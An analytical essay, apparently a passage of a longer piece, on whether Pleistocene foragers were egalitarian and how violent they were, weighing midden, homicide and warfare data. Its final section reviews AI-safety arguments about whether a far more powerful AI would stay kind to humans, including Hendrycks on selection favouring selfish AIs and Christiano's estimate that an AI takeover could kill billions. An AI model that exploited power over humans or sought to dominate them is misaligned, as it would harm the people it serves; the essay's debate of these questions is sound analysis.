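These are findings about diet. A midden shows that people ate a lot of shellfish in one place, but they could have lived there all year or come back for a few weeks each spring over several centuries. Even if they did stay, they might have lived in small groups, and a large group might have had no chief. Singh and Glowacki rely on more recent societies to infer permanent settlement, large groups and chiefs from diet.

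Their own list of settled foragers shows how uncertain the last step is. It marks half of the societies as unequal, but only one of the eight in Africa, and it marks none of those eight as having large groups. Two of the eight lived on the South African coast within the past 4,500 years. The list marks the southern one, which ate seals and other marine animals, as unequal, but not the western one, which relied especially on shellfish. If all four midden sites belonged to settled communities, we would expect two of them to be unequal at the rate for the whole list, but only 0.5 at the African rate. Neither rate is reliable enough for a real estimate.

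Singh and Glowacki claim more in their abstract than this evidence supports. They write that findings from the 27 sites suggest that settled life, large groups, inequality and large-scale cooperation likely existed throughout the Late Pleistocene. The sites do show that people lived on foods that sometimes support such societies, which removes one old objection to the model, that nobody exploited the sea until recently.

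### Coasts under the sea

Rising seas may have destroyed or hidden the best evidence. During the coldest part of the last ice age, ice sheets held so much water that the sea was about 120 metres lower than it is now. It has rarely been as high as today in the past 200,000 years, so a village on the shore would usually have been on what is now sea floor. Some of the best coastal evidence in Africa comes from caves near the old shoreline that were high enough to escape the water. Archaeologists have also done much less work in Africa than in Europe or North America.

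The lack of early villages on the African coast is therefore weak evidence that there were none, but drowned sites that no one has found cannot support the model either. Inland sites are less affected by this loss. Singh and Glowacki describe deposits near Lake Edward, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people seem to have moved camp rarely 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, and a large population in the Upper Egyptian Nile valley until about 75,000 years ago. They report no signs of rank from either place. Rivers can also bury or wash away settlements, so this is only modest evidence against early hierarchy, but it is less distorted by lost sites than the coastal evidence.

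### How many people a few rich places could hold

Settled societies would matter for human evolution even if they were rare, provided enough people lived in them. In the example from Singh and Glowacki given above, one territory in 500 is crowded. If *f* is the share of territories that are crowded, *D* is their density and *d* is the density everywhere else, the share of people who live in crowded places is

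$$s = \frac{fD}{fD + (1-f)d}$$

With *D* at the New Guinean figure of 2,500 people per 100 square kilometres and *d* at the Ju/'hoansi's 10 to 16, the result depends heavily on *f*, which nobody knows for the Pleistocene:

| Crowded territories | Share of people if *d* is 10 | Share of people if *d* is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 84% | 76% |
| 1 in 500 | 33% | 24% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 3% |

Singh and Glowacki conclude that one person in four would live in the crowded place, but equally plausible numbers would make it one in thirty. The share depends as much on density as on the number of places. If the crowded territory in their example held 250 people instead of 2,500, its share would again fall to between 3 and 5 per cent. The New Guinean figure comes from people who ate sago as well as fish and crowded together partly for protection, so it may be far too high for an African shore.

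*f* also depends on how long each place was densely settled. A stretch of coast that supported a dense village for one millennium in ten adds only a tenth as much as one that always supported one. The sea moved back and forth across the continental shelf throughout the Late Pleistocene, so many good fishing places probably did not last, though the moving shoreline could also have created new ones.

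Singh and Glowacki also argue from present-day psychology. People seek dominance even in egalitarian societies, and they readily favour strangers assigned to their group for reasons as trivial as shirt colour. Singh and Glowacki think these tendencies make more sense if our ancestors often lived in large or unequal societies. The argument about dominance is weak against Boehm, who holds that the desire to dominate is older than forager equality and persisted under it. The argument about strangers is somewhat better, though mobile foragers also meet many people from outside their camp at ceremonies that can draw hundreds.

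### Before 40,000 years ago

There is very little direct evidence about rank from before 40,000 years ago, although that period covers about three-quarters of the Late Pleistocene and nearly nine-tenths of the time that anatomically modern humans have existed. D'Errico and Vanhaeren know of only three Middle Stone Age burial sites in Africa, from about 74,000, 68,000 and 40,000 years ago. At the oldest, Border Cave in South Africa, a child was buried with a single pierced shell. Early modern humans in western Asia and Neanderthals also buried some of their dead, but nothing like the Sungir beads is known from this period. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa used pigment by 100,000 years ago and wore shell ornaments by 70,000, but these decorations don't show that some people outranked others.

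The lack of archaeological evidence for hierarchy supports the nomadic-egalitarian model less than it seems to. Levelling through mockery, meat sharing or families leaving camp leaves no more trace than a chief who rules by reputation. Small camps and simple graves are consistent with equality, but also with a band dominated by one violent man and his brothers. For this period, both models rest mainly on what recent foragers do in similar surroundings.

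Archaeologists could do more to connect what Pleistocene people ate with how their societies were organized. The chemistry of teeth and bones can show whether people moved about or stayed put, and larger samples of ancient DNA could reveal the size of populations and how they mixed. Genetic research suggests that forager populations today are smaller and more isolated than their Pleistocene predecessors. Better surveys of the sea floor, and of coasts that escaped flooding, might turn up the villages that Singh and Glowacki expect. Excavators would then need enough houses, stores and graves from one community to compare its richest members with everyone else and find out whether it had ranks.

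## How violent foragers were, and who was killed

Mockery works on a man who cares what his neighbours think, but if he is ready to use force, the others must be able to kill him, and he must know it. Boehm's theory therefore predicts some killing among people who enforce equality, although those who make a credible threat may rarely have to carry it out. Frequent raiding would tend to undermine equality, because war can strengthen chiefs and make it dangerous to leave them. A high death rate could therefore mean either that foragers kept bullies in check or that they needed chiefs, depending on who killed whom.

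### What to count and how to count it

A homicide usually has a personal motive, such as jealousy or an insult. In an execution, members of a group kill one of their own with general approval. A feud is a series of revenge killings between families, and a war sets one group against another. Real cases often fit more than one of these descriptions. Suppose three brothers ambush a man from a neighbouring band because he killed their father. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg 2013) would class this as interpersonal violence, because the brothers took revenge on a particular killer. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) would count it as war, because members of one group joined forces to harm a member of another.

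Some researchers report killings per 100,000 people a year, and others report the share of all deaths that were killings. *How violent was the pre agricultural world* (2023) uses the yearly rate for living foragers and the percentage of injured skeletons for ancient ones, and warns that these are different measures. The rate and the share of deaths are related through the overall death rate:

$$\text{share of deaths} = \frac{\text{killings per 100,000 a year}}{\text{all deaths per 100,000 a year}}$$

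The psychologist Steven Pinker claimed that at least 14 per cent of prehistoric foragers died violently. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* converts this to at least 420 killings per 100,000 people a year, which implies that about 3 per cent of the population died each year from all causes. In a modern country where 1 per cent die each year, the same rate of killing would account for 42 per cent of deaths. So two peoples with the same share of violent deaths can have very different murder rates.

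### Killings among the Ju/'hoansi

In 1959 Elizabeth Marshall Thomas published *The Harmless People*, a memoir of her family's time with the Ju/'hoansi. Lee admired the book but found it hard to reconcile with his own fieldwork, since he and his colleagues documented about 25 homicides over 50 years. Knauft (1987), in *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies*, gives the homicide rate from Lee's original survey as 29.3 per 100,000 people a year, or 41.9 for 1920–55 alone.

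Both rates fit a count of 22 killings among about 1,500 people. Over 50 years, 1,500 people live 75,000 person-years, which gives a rate of 29.3 per 100,000. Over the 35 years from 1920 to 1955, they live 52,500 person-years, which gives 41.9. If both rates count the same 22 killings, there were none in the following fifteen years. Knauft attributes the higher early rate to the lack of colonial interference, and by the 1970s a government-appointed headman lived in Ju/'hoansi territory.

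In a population this small, the rate for any single year means very little, because one killing raises it from zero to 67 per 100,000. Even over fifty years, 22 killings would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 18 to 44 per 100,000 if they happened independently of one another. The true range is wider because revenge makes one killing lead to another.

The same arithmetic explains how fieldworkers could live among people with a high murder rate and think them peaceful. If *r* is the yearly chance that any one person is killed, *N* the number of people and *T* the number of years, the chance of seeing no killing is roughly

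$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rNT}$$

An anthropologist who spends two years with 300 people whose homicide rate is 29.3 per 100,000 a year has an 84 per cent chance of seeing no killing. Knauft makes this point about the Semai of Malaya, whose ethnographer called them "a nonviolent people" but knew of at least two murders between 1955 and 1977 in a study population of about 300, which comes to 30 per 100,000 a year. Knauft thinks such societies are mostly calm, with few quarrels, but that their rare fights are often deadly. The explorer Knud Rasmussen surveyed the men of one Inuit community and found that nine out of fifteen had killed someone and two more had tried.

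It is harder to say whether the Ju/'hoansi were violent compared with other people. Their homicide rate was almost three times that of the United States in the 1980s and similar to Detroit's 40.1 per 100,000 in 1972. Knauft also contrasts it with rates of 2.2 to 5.5 among several African farming peoples, but he took those from studies published in 1960, after decades of colonial policing. Lee points out that American victims could be treated in emergency rooms and that city murder rates leave out wars. He estimates that violence killed Europeans at close to 100 per 100,000 a year between 1914 and 1945, while the Ju/'hoansi fought no wars in the twentieth century. He also estimates that homicide caused 1.0 to 1.6 per cent of Ju/'hoansi deaths.

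### War and the evolution of altruism

Bowles arrived at a much higher figure for violence between groups. He wanted to know whether war could have favoured altruism, meaning behaviour that helps other group members but disadvantages oneself. If groups with more altruists win more wars, altruism can spread even though each altruist leaves fewer children than a selfish neighbour. Bowles searched 34 sources on foragers, rejected 14 as unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, and re-estimated some of the rest. He ended up with 8 estimates from ethnography and 15 from archaeology. On average, war caused 14 per cent of deaths in each set.

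He then calculated the largest cost, *c\**, that an altruistic trait could impose and still spread. In his model it is

$$c^* = 4\delta\lambda\left(\frac{F}{1-F} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where δ is the share of deaths due to war, λ is how strongly an extra share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning, *F* is the genetic difference between groups and *n* is the size of a group's breeding generation. For the Anbara of northern Australia, δ is 0.045. With λ at 2, *F* at 0.04 and *n* at 26, *c\** comes to 0.029, or nearly 3 per cent of a person's reproduction. For the Murngin, a more warlike people in the same region, δ is 0.207 and *c\** is 0.133. These are substantial costs. Without competition between groups, a trait that cost 3 per cent would fall from 90 per cent of the population to 10 per cent in about 150 generations.

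The weakest part of Bowles's model is λ, which he says nobody can measure for foragers, so the value of 2 is an assumption. He also says his result shows only that war could have had this effect. Still, the model offers an alternative to the fourth premise. Boehm thought altruism spread because levelling reduced competition within the band, whereas in Bowles's model it spreads because bands fight one another, and such altruism might extend only to one's own side.

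The average of 14 per cent comes from estimates that range from zero at a site in Niger to 46 per cent at one in Nubia. Only two of the fifteen archaeological estimates date wholly from before the Holocene. Those two, 46 per cent and 3 per cent, come from the same part of the Nile valley. Many of the others are for people who lived within the past 6,000 years, some of them in settled communities on the Pacific coast of North America. Bowles also describes the figures as shares of adult deaths in his list of cases, but as shares of total mortality in his summary. The difference could be large, because many foragers die in childhood. If half of all deaths are of children and war kills only adults, 14 per cent of adult deaths is 7 per cent of all deaths.

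### A count of 148 killings

Fry and Söderberg studied individual killings in mobile forager societies, leaving out settled and mounted foragers. They took 21 societies from the standard sample of 186, using other researchers' ratings so that they could not pick convenient cases, and read the earliest good ethnographies of each. These described 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi of northern Australia. Three societies, including the Mbuti, had none.

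| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal, including revenge on a particular killer | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Execution within the group | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Execution of outsiders | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Accident or starvation cannibalism | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Fry and Söderberg conclude that most killings among mobile foragers were homicides rather than acts of war. In 55 per cent of the events where they could identify everyone involved, one person killed one other person. Only two killings arose from disputes over borders or resources. They had expected this, because mobile foragers have relatives in many camps, few stores worth stealing and no leader who can order anyone to fight.

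Fry and Söderberg's count does not measure how dangerous life was, because they did not compare the killings with population size or with deaths from other causes. They also counted events, so a raid that killed five people counts the same as a stabbing that killed one. In about a fifth of the events, several people killed more than one victim, so group attacks probably caused a larger share of deaths than of events. Early ethnographies also miss many killings. Fry and Söderberg list four for the !Kung, while Lee and his colleagues collected 25 by asking about the past.

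### How societies and definitions produce the disagreement

In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that he had never claimed most killings were acts of war. His model requires only that groups sometimes fight and that those with more altruists tend to win. The Tiwi show how much the two measures differ. They are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but Bowles estimates that war caused 10 per cent of Tiwi deaths, below his average.

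Bowles also argued that killers' motives do not matter to evolution. If several members of one group kill a member of another, the effect on the population is the same whether they wanted land or revenge. Disputes between groups make up 34 per cent of the events in Fry and Söderberg's count. Adding every feud and every act of revenge on a particular killer would raise this to 49 per cent. Without the Tiwi, the share would rise from 15 to 33 per cent. The share that fits Bowles's definition is probably between the lower and higher figures in each case, since some avengers acted alone or killed members of their own group.

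Differences in definition cannot explain the whole gap, however. If war caused 14 per cent of all deaths and 49 per cent of killings, then killings made up 29 per cent of all deaths. If war caused only 34 per cent of killings, the narrower figure, then killings made up 41 per cent. Both shares are many times what Lee found among the Ju/'hoansi. Bowles's average and Fry and Söderberg's breakdown of motives therefore cannot both be typical of mobile foragers. Bowles is right, though, that Fry and Söderberg did not refute his model, which works even at the Anbara's level of warfare.

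The choice of societies therefore matters a great deal. Fry and Söderberg object that Bowles counted massacres of indigenous people by armed ranchers and settlers. Bowles replies that this affects only two of his 23 estimates, and that dropping them lowers the ethnographic average from 14 to 11 per cent. He argues that their sample is biased towards peace, because it leaves out settled foragers and the societies in it lived under states that tried to suppress fighting. He also found that they had missed attacks in the Andaman Islands in which one tribe killed four people from other tribes between 1872 and 1902.

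Settled foragers do not explain the high ethnographic average, though. Bowles marks two of his eight ethnographic groups as sedentary, the Tiwi and the Modoc of California, and without them the average rises slightly, to 15 per cent. Fry and Söderberg, however, count the Tiwi as mobile. The archaeological average depends more on settled foragers. Thirty sites in British Columbia, for example, have a combined figure of 23 per cent.

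Other samples are less defensible. Lee describes a 2007 talk in which Pinker showed male death rates from violence for seven supposed hunter-gatherer societies, ranging from 8 to 58 per cent. Six were gardeners from New Guinea or South America, and only the Murngin were foragers.

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species. Related species tend to have similar percentages, so the researchers could predict a figure for humans from our position on the mammal family tree. They predicted 2 per cent, compared with an average of 0.3 per cent for mammals in general, and estimated 1.8 per cent for the ancestor of the apes. Killing within a species is more common among mammals that live in groups and defend territories, as humans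 do.

Gómez and colleagues then compared the prediction with data on more than 600 human populations. Prehistoric bands and tribes did not differ significantly from the prediction, recent bands and tribes were more violent than predicted, and modern states were less violent. The team thinks it found less prehistoric violence than earlier researchers partly because it included more populations and gave larger samples more weight. Weighting can make a large difference. If 23 of the 50 people in one cemetery died violently and none of the 950 in another did, the average of the two cemeteries' rates is 23 per cent, but only 2.3 per cent of all the people died violently.

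The 2 per cent is a prediction from related species, which can differ sharply. Chimpanzees kill one another far more than bonobos do, although the two are equally close relatives of ours. Gómez and colleagues also combined war, homicide, infanticide and execution in a single figure, so we can't tell from it whether the victims were bullies, infants or enemies. If 3 per cent of people died each year, 2 per cent of deaths would be 60 killings per 100,000 people a year, about twice the Ju/'hoansi rate over fifty years. Some of those killings could have been levelling by force, but many could have been ordinary murders.

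Glowacki notes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that the debate is heated because many people assume the answer has important implications for human nature today. For equality, who killed whom matters more than how many were killed. Fry and Söderberg recorded nine husbands who killed their wives and no wives who killed their husbands, and women took part in only 4 per cent of killings. Men could protect themselves from one another by threatening to kill, but women could seldom protect themselves from men this way.

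### Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

The figure of 46 per cent in Bowles's list comes from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley that is at least 13,400 years old. Its excavators found stone points among the bones in the 1960s, and later writers often cited the site as the earliest evidence of organised war. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues re-examined all 61 skeletons under a microscope and found 106 previously unrecorded lesions (*New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, 2021). Of the 61 people, 41 had a lesion, healed or unhealed, and 16 had injuries that had not begun to heal when they died. Projectiles such as arrows or spears caused most of the wounds.

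Ten people had both healed and fresh injuries from violence, so they had survived one attack before suffering another. One man over 30 had stone chips embedded in an old wound in his thigh and a fresh puncture in his shoulder blade. Men and women had injuries at about the same rate, and a child of about four had projectile wounds to the head and leg. Crevecoeur and colleagues think the people in the cemetery were injured in repeated fighting over a long period rather than in a single battle, and that severe changes in climate and in the flow of the Nile probably caused the fighting.

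The unhealed injuries suggest that at least 26 per cent of these people died violently, if those injuries killed them. The share could be higher, since an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone. Attacks on women and small children look more like raids than the execution of a bully, but the skeletons cannot show whether the attackers came from another group or whether either side had a chief.

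Nataruk, an early Holocene site near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is about 10,000 years old. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues excavated it and reported in 2016 that ten of twelve largely intact skeletons showed signs of violent death. They interpreted the site as a massacre of one group of foragers by another. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues disputed this, arguing that the weight of sediment could have caused much of the skull damage and that the positions of the bodies were consistent with deliberate burial, perhaps at different times. Blades found in or near some of the bodies still make it likely that several people were attacked. But if Stojanowski's team is right about the burials, Nataruk is evidence of several killings and not necessarily of a massacre.

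A later case from southern Africa shows that such attacks did not begin with European contact. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (Mole, Sealy and colleagues 2024) describes at least ten people buried together in the early fifteenth century, decades before the first Europeans arrived. Three of the young people had holes in their skulls from a blade. However, herders had lived in the region for many centuries by then, so the case is a poor guide to violence in a world where everyone was a forager.

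Lee cites a survey by Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who looked for signs of violence on 2,930 skeletons from 400 sites older than 8000 BC. They found none at more than 390 of the sites. They counted 24 victims at Jebel Sahaba, and the only others Lee mentions are a few individuals from Italy and Ukraine. Haas and Piscitelli conclude that war was rare before farming.

The survey is weaker evidence of peace than it seems, because violent deaths can leave no mark on the bones that survive. Bowles cites records from the American Indian Wars in which fewer than a third of arrows struck bone, and a collection of Californian skeletons in which more than 90 per cent of the bones are missing. If 14 per cent of Haas and Piscitelli's 2,930 people had died violently, that would be about 410 victims. If only one in ten of those deaths left a recognisable mark, 41 skeletons would have one, which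 is not far above the number they found. The survey's known victims are heavily concentrated in one cemetery, which fits occasional outbreaks of severe fighting better than constant war everywhere.

### How many killings were executions

In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm surveyed 50 mobile forager societies that he considered similar to those of the Late Pleistocene and found reports of capital punishment in roughly half. The victims included repeat murderers and other bullies, as well as people feared as sorcerers. Since ethnographers often miss killings, he thought the practice had probably been more widespread than reported.

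A tally of societies cannot show what share of killings were executions. If 50 societies had ten recorded killings each, and 25 of those societies had a single execution among the ten, half the societies would have executed someone but only 5 per cent of the killings would be executions. Fry and Söderberg's count of events is more useful. Only 3 of their 148 events, or 2 per cent, were executions within the group. Another 17 were revenge against a particular killer, which could also rid a camp of a dangerous man. Including these would bring the share to about 14 per cent.

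Both figures may be too low for the Ju/'hoansi. Knauft cites the anthropologist Patricia Draper, who wrote that a significant number of their homicides were "assassinations of people who had proven to be incorrigible". Lee recorded one case in which people shot a man with so many arrows that he looked like a porcupine. Inuit groups sometimes joined in killing repeat murderers, chronic liars and suspected sorcerers. Because everyone accepted such a killing, the victim's relatives did not avenge it. Knauft calls killing "the ultimate leveling mechanism" in these societies.

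Not everyone whom a group executed was trying to dominate it. A man who murders repeatedly threatens everyone, but a group can also unite against a suspected sorcerer, who may be an unpopular person blamed for a death from disease. The Gebusi, who garden as well as forage, had no leaders and disliked boasting, yet they killed so many suspected sorcerers that their murder rate was among the highest ever reported.

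Executions may have been few because the threat of them worked. If everyone knows that a camp will kill a persistent bully, few people will keep bullying others. But executions would also be rare if nobody dared to attack a violent man. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many feared men died of old age, and ethnographers seldom recorded that.

### Whether executions made humans calmer

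The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that executions changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with chimpanzees, humans rarely fly into a rage at one another but are very good at organised killing. Wrangham thinks that once people could use language to conspire, several weaker men could agree to kill a bully and ambush him at little risk to themselves. Over hundreds of thousands of years, hot-tempered men died earlier and left fewer children, and humans became calmer. He calls this self-domestication because breeders also produce tame animals by removing the aggressive ones.

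The theory starts from Boehm's coalitions but does not require a peaceful past. People could have become less quick-tempered while remaining as good at planned killing of enemies, or even getting better at it. Wrangham and Glowacki had already used a model based on chimpanzee raids to argue that humans evolved a tendency to kill members of other groups. Fry and Söderberg set out to test this claim, among others.

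An obvious objection is that executions were too rare to have much effect. Bowles's benchmark makes it possible to check this roughly. A trait that costs 3 per cent of a person's reproduction falls from 90 to 10 per cent of the population in about 150 generations, and the time is inversely proportional to the cost:

$$t \approx \frac{4.4}{s}$$

where *s* is the cost and *t* the number of generations. If killings were 2 per cent of deaths and executions were 2 per cent of killings, executions caused 0.04 per cent of deaths. Suppose a hot temper lowered reproduction by that much. It would take about 11,000 generations to become rare, or 275,000 years at 25 years each. If executions were ten times as common, it would take about 27,500 years. Rare executions could therefore have mattered, but at the lowest rate they would have needed nearly the whole history of anatomically modern humans.

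These assumptions are generous to Wrangham in some ways. Many victims had probably already had children, others died for supposed sorcery, and no single gene determines a person's temper. If cunning bullies survived while clumsy ones died, executions would also have selected for better scheming. But the threat of execution might have made hot-tempered men less attractive as husbands or allies, which would have strengthened selection against hot tempers without more deaths.

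Other causes could have produced the same result. Women may have preferred calmer men, or camps may have driven out quarrelsome people and refused to share with them. Bonobos became much less violent than chimpanzees without using language to plan executions. Wrangham replies that these other pressures would not have stopped a determined man who was stronger than everyone else. That is a good argument that the hardest cases required execution, but it does not show that such men were common enough for their execution to explain most of the change.

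Researchers also dispute the physical evidence. Wrangham points out that humans have smaller faces and less pronounced brows than their ancestors, and that domestic animals often differ from wild ones in similar ways. His best-known comparison is a Russian experiment in which breeders selected foxes for tameness and saw floppy ears and patchy coats appear. Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2020 that the foxes descended from Canadian fur-farm animals, which had some of these traits before the experiment began. If tameness does not reliably change the body, researchers cannot use skulls to tell when or why humans became calmer.

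Wrangham's account of equality is also less comforting than Boehm's. Men who can plan a killing together have power over everyone outside their group, and Wrangham thinks they used it to enforce rules that suited them. A coalition of older men could overthrow a bully and then threaten young men or women who disobeyed.

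## What arguments about AI take from this anthropology

Some writers on AI safety reason from the conditions in which human kindness evolved to how future AI systems might treat people. Two of their arguments start from rough parity, the balance of power in which nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. One is a warning about AI that is much stronger than humans:

1. Human kindness evolved among people of roughly equal power.
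2. People stay kind partly because they still live among others who can stop them.
3. Advanced AI will be far more powerful than humans.
4. So nobody can assume that advanced AI would be kind to humans, even if its social motives resembled ours.

The conclusion is only that kindness is not guaranteed, and the first two premises support it in different ways. If kindness evolved among equals but is now a fixed part of human nature, an AI with a copy of that nature might stay kind after it became powerful. If kindness also depends on other people's ability to retaliate, the same AI might become less kind once nobody could stop it.

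The other argument is hopeful:

1. Agents that cannot dominate one another do better over time by cooperating.
2. Agents shaped by such conditions come to value cooperation for its own sake, as humans did.
3. Developers could train many AIs of similar power together.
4. So those AIs may value cooperation too.

The hopeful argument is reassuring only if the AIs would also cooperate with humans, who may be much weaker, and would keep valuing cooperation even if one of them became more powerful than the rest. The two arguments share the premise that parity encourages kindness, but differ on whether kindness lasts once parity is gone.

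### Who makes the arguments

In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), Cameron Berg proposed that researchers work out the computations behind human helpfulness and build a refined version of them into AI. Many safety proposals rely on a human to judge what an AI does, and Berg inferred that their designers must trust something about how human minds work. Joe Kwon, a recent graduate moving into AI alignment research, gave the plainest version of the warning in a comment, asking whether human values arose and stay stable only because people evolved and live among "loads of other agents with roughly equal power as ourselves". The question is listed in *All of Joe Kwon's Comments + Replies*, which indicates that the "Joe" in Berg's answer is Kwon and not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

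Kwon asked about both the origin of kindness and its stability within a lifetime. Berg, who said he had not thought much about the subject, took this to imply that helpfulness would be less stable in a very unequal world, because trusting people would be exploited. That worry is about the weaker side, but the warning is about the stronger side, which can exploit others at little risk.

In his post, Berg had already responded to a related objection, that human values might become dangerous in a superintelligent AI. He argued that intelligence and goals vary independently, and that more intelligent people are no less helpful than others. One commenter replied that differences in intelligence between people are tiny. Intelligence is also different from power. A brilliant Hadza man is as easy to shoot in his sleep as anyone else, so studies of intelligent people cannot show what someone would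 do if nobody could harm him.

Another comment on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asserts that human helpfulness "really requires relatively equivalent power levels" and cites how people treat animals other than pets as an example of what happens otherwise. A reply suggested training AI agents with very different amounts of computing power to see how stable their helpful behaviour is. Someone else first thought that people behave well because others keep them in check, but later settled on a mixture of causes, since some rulers have been benevolent.

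Both arguments appear in a separate online exchange from 2023 about whether an AI could come to want other people's preferences fulfilled. A commenter argued that agents of similar strength are naturally nice to one another because many different goals lead them to behave in the same way. For example, one AI might want people to get what they now want, while another wants as many satisfied wishes as possible. Both will be helpful while they are weak, but if they become powerful, the second could change people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy.

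The reply describes a thought experiment in which the kindest and wisest person the reader knows becomes the most powerful being in the world. If the change also removed any evolved urge to exploit power, that person might well stay kind. An AI that started out about as strong as everyone around it might likewise keep its motives as it gained power. This is close to the full hopeful argument, but it assumes that the urge to exploit power is gone, and Boehm thought that urge survived even a very long period of equality.

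Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a similar warning in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), but his main argument does not depend on Pleistocene people having had equal power. He thinks that nice people had more children because niceness helped them win trust and form alliances. Other traits, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read, could have had the same effect. Even among minds that do adopt their partners' goals, much depends on how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares also mentions that power corrupts people and that an AI might have its own version of this weakness. He cites no research on foragers.

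*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also stresses accidents of history. It traces friendship to the need for allies in a tribe. It suggests that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people, in which our ancestors used their own brains as a model and so came to hurt a little when they imagined someone's pain. A note mentions selection pressures on hunter-gatherers but cites no study of them.

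The supplement also says that Christian universalism helped end slavery, and it expresses doubt that people would have come to accept equal moral standing whatever course history took. Evidence from the Northwest Coast partly supports this view. Missions there sheltered people who escaped slavery, but they were only one of several causes of its decline.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is the only one of these writers to use research on foragers. In a 2023 paper on natural selection and AI, he cites Boehm on how weapons make weak people dangerous, how groups restrain would-be rulers, and why humans have a conscience, which Boehm thought evolved to keep people out of trouble. Hendrycks uses these ideas mainly to suggest remedies. He bases his warning more on competition, which he expects to favour selfish AIs over those that put human interests first.

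| Argument | Does it depend on equal power? | Evidence about foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon's question | Yes, in the past and the present | None |
| Comments on Berg's post | Yes, mainly in the present | None |
| The 2023 exchange on preferences | Yes | None |
| Soares | No | Assumes an ancestral environment |
| *Human Values Are Contingent* | No | Assumes tribal life |
| Hendrycks | Partly | Cites Boehm |

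### Reasons to cooperate with someone weaker

Hendrycks asks whether each of the main biological mechanisms behind cooperation would protect humans from a much stronger AI. The one most closely tied to power is reciprocity, in which people help those who can repay them or who might tell others about the help. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return. Hendrycks expects AIs to trade favours with humans only while humans are useful to them.

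Kin selection works differently. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

$$rb > c$$

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the one who gets help and *c* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so helping a brother pays if he gains more than twice what it costs. An AI shares no ancestry with humans, so *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks thinks kin selection among AIs would more likely make them favour one another.

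Kin selection also shows that the warning's first premise is too broad. Parents are far stronger than their babies, who cannot leave or retaliate, yet parents everywhere care for them. Some human kindness therefore evolved between extremely unequal people. The premise is more plausible if it covers only kindness to people outside the family, which is the kind that matters for AI.

Group selection offers humans little more protection, because a group that included humans would have to outcompete groups made up only of AIs. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that harming humans is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this requires moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that the AI chooses to act on. An AI that set out to maximise happiness might decide to replace humans with something happier.

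The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to the idea that an overwhelmingly powerful AI would care nothing for humans. He points out that people care a little about what even powerless creatures want. They kill cows for some benefit, but not for trivial reasons. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak beings existed. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, so a millionth of it is 100 million dollars. A very powerful AI might be able to keep humans alive and comfortable with a similarly small share of its resources.

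Christiano also draws the opposite conclusion from the argument from accidents of history. If human kindness has ten separate causes, such as the need to trade favours, a habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place, and religion, other minds would lack some of them but might have causes of their own. If many small causes add up, it would be surprising if humans were far kinder than every other kind of mind. AIs also learn from human writing, in settings that reward them for being kind to people or at least seeming so.

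Soares doubts that people are kind in quite this way. He thinks humans who met a young alien species would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to grant its wishes. An AI might likewise care about something close to human wishes and spend its resources on that instead. He accepts that existing people would have a decent chance of a good future if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to their preferences in exactly the right way, but he thinks there are too many wrong ways to do it.

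People's treatment of cows suggests that kindness can survive when power is unequal but becomes much less reliable. Christiano's reply therefore counts against the version of the warning that says kindness disappears as soon as power becomes unequal, but not against the claim that kindness cannot be assumed. He is not reassured himself, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He also found one opposing argument compelling: evolution shaped human kindness while people were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent, so kindness might eventually disappear if it were a handicap in that training.

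### From social conditions to inherited dispositions

Living among equals could affect behaviour in at least three ways. Natural selection can change inherited dispositions over many generations, and upbringing can change what people value within a lifetime. Neighbours can also deter bad behaviour by punishing it, without changing what anyone wants. Someone who is kind by nature or upbringing might stay kind after gaining overwhelming power, but someone who was only avoiding punishment would no longer have a reason to hold back.

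All three probably affected foragers, and they are hard to tell apart. The Lanoh of Malaysia began to compete more for leadership soon after they moved into larger communities, which is far too quick for genetic change. When Hadza players divided food in private, some gave food away although nobody could make them, while others took everything they could. People's motives therefore vary, and ordinary camp life often hides the difference.

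Singh and Glowacki explain how customs could still have shaped inherited dispositions. People would have had to build similar societies whenever they lived in similar places, or stay in one kind of society long enough for selection to act. Either way, the society would have affected who left more children. If Pleistocene people often lived under chiefs, selection could have adapted them to ranked societies as well as to egalitarian bands.

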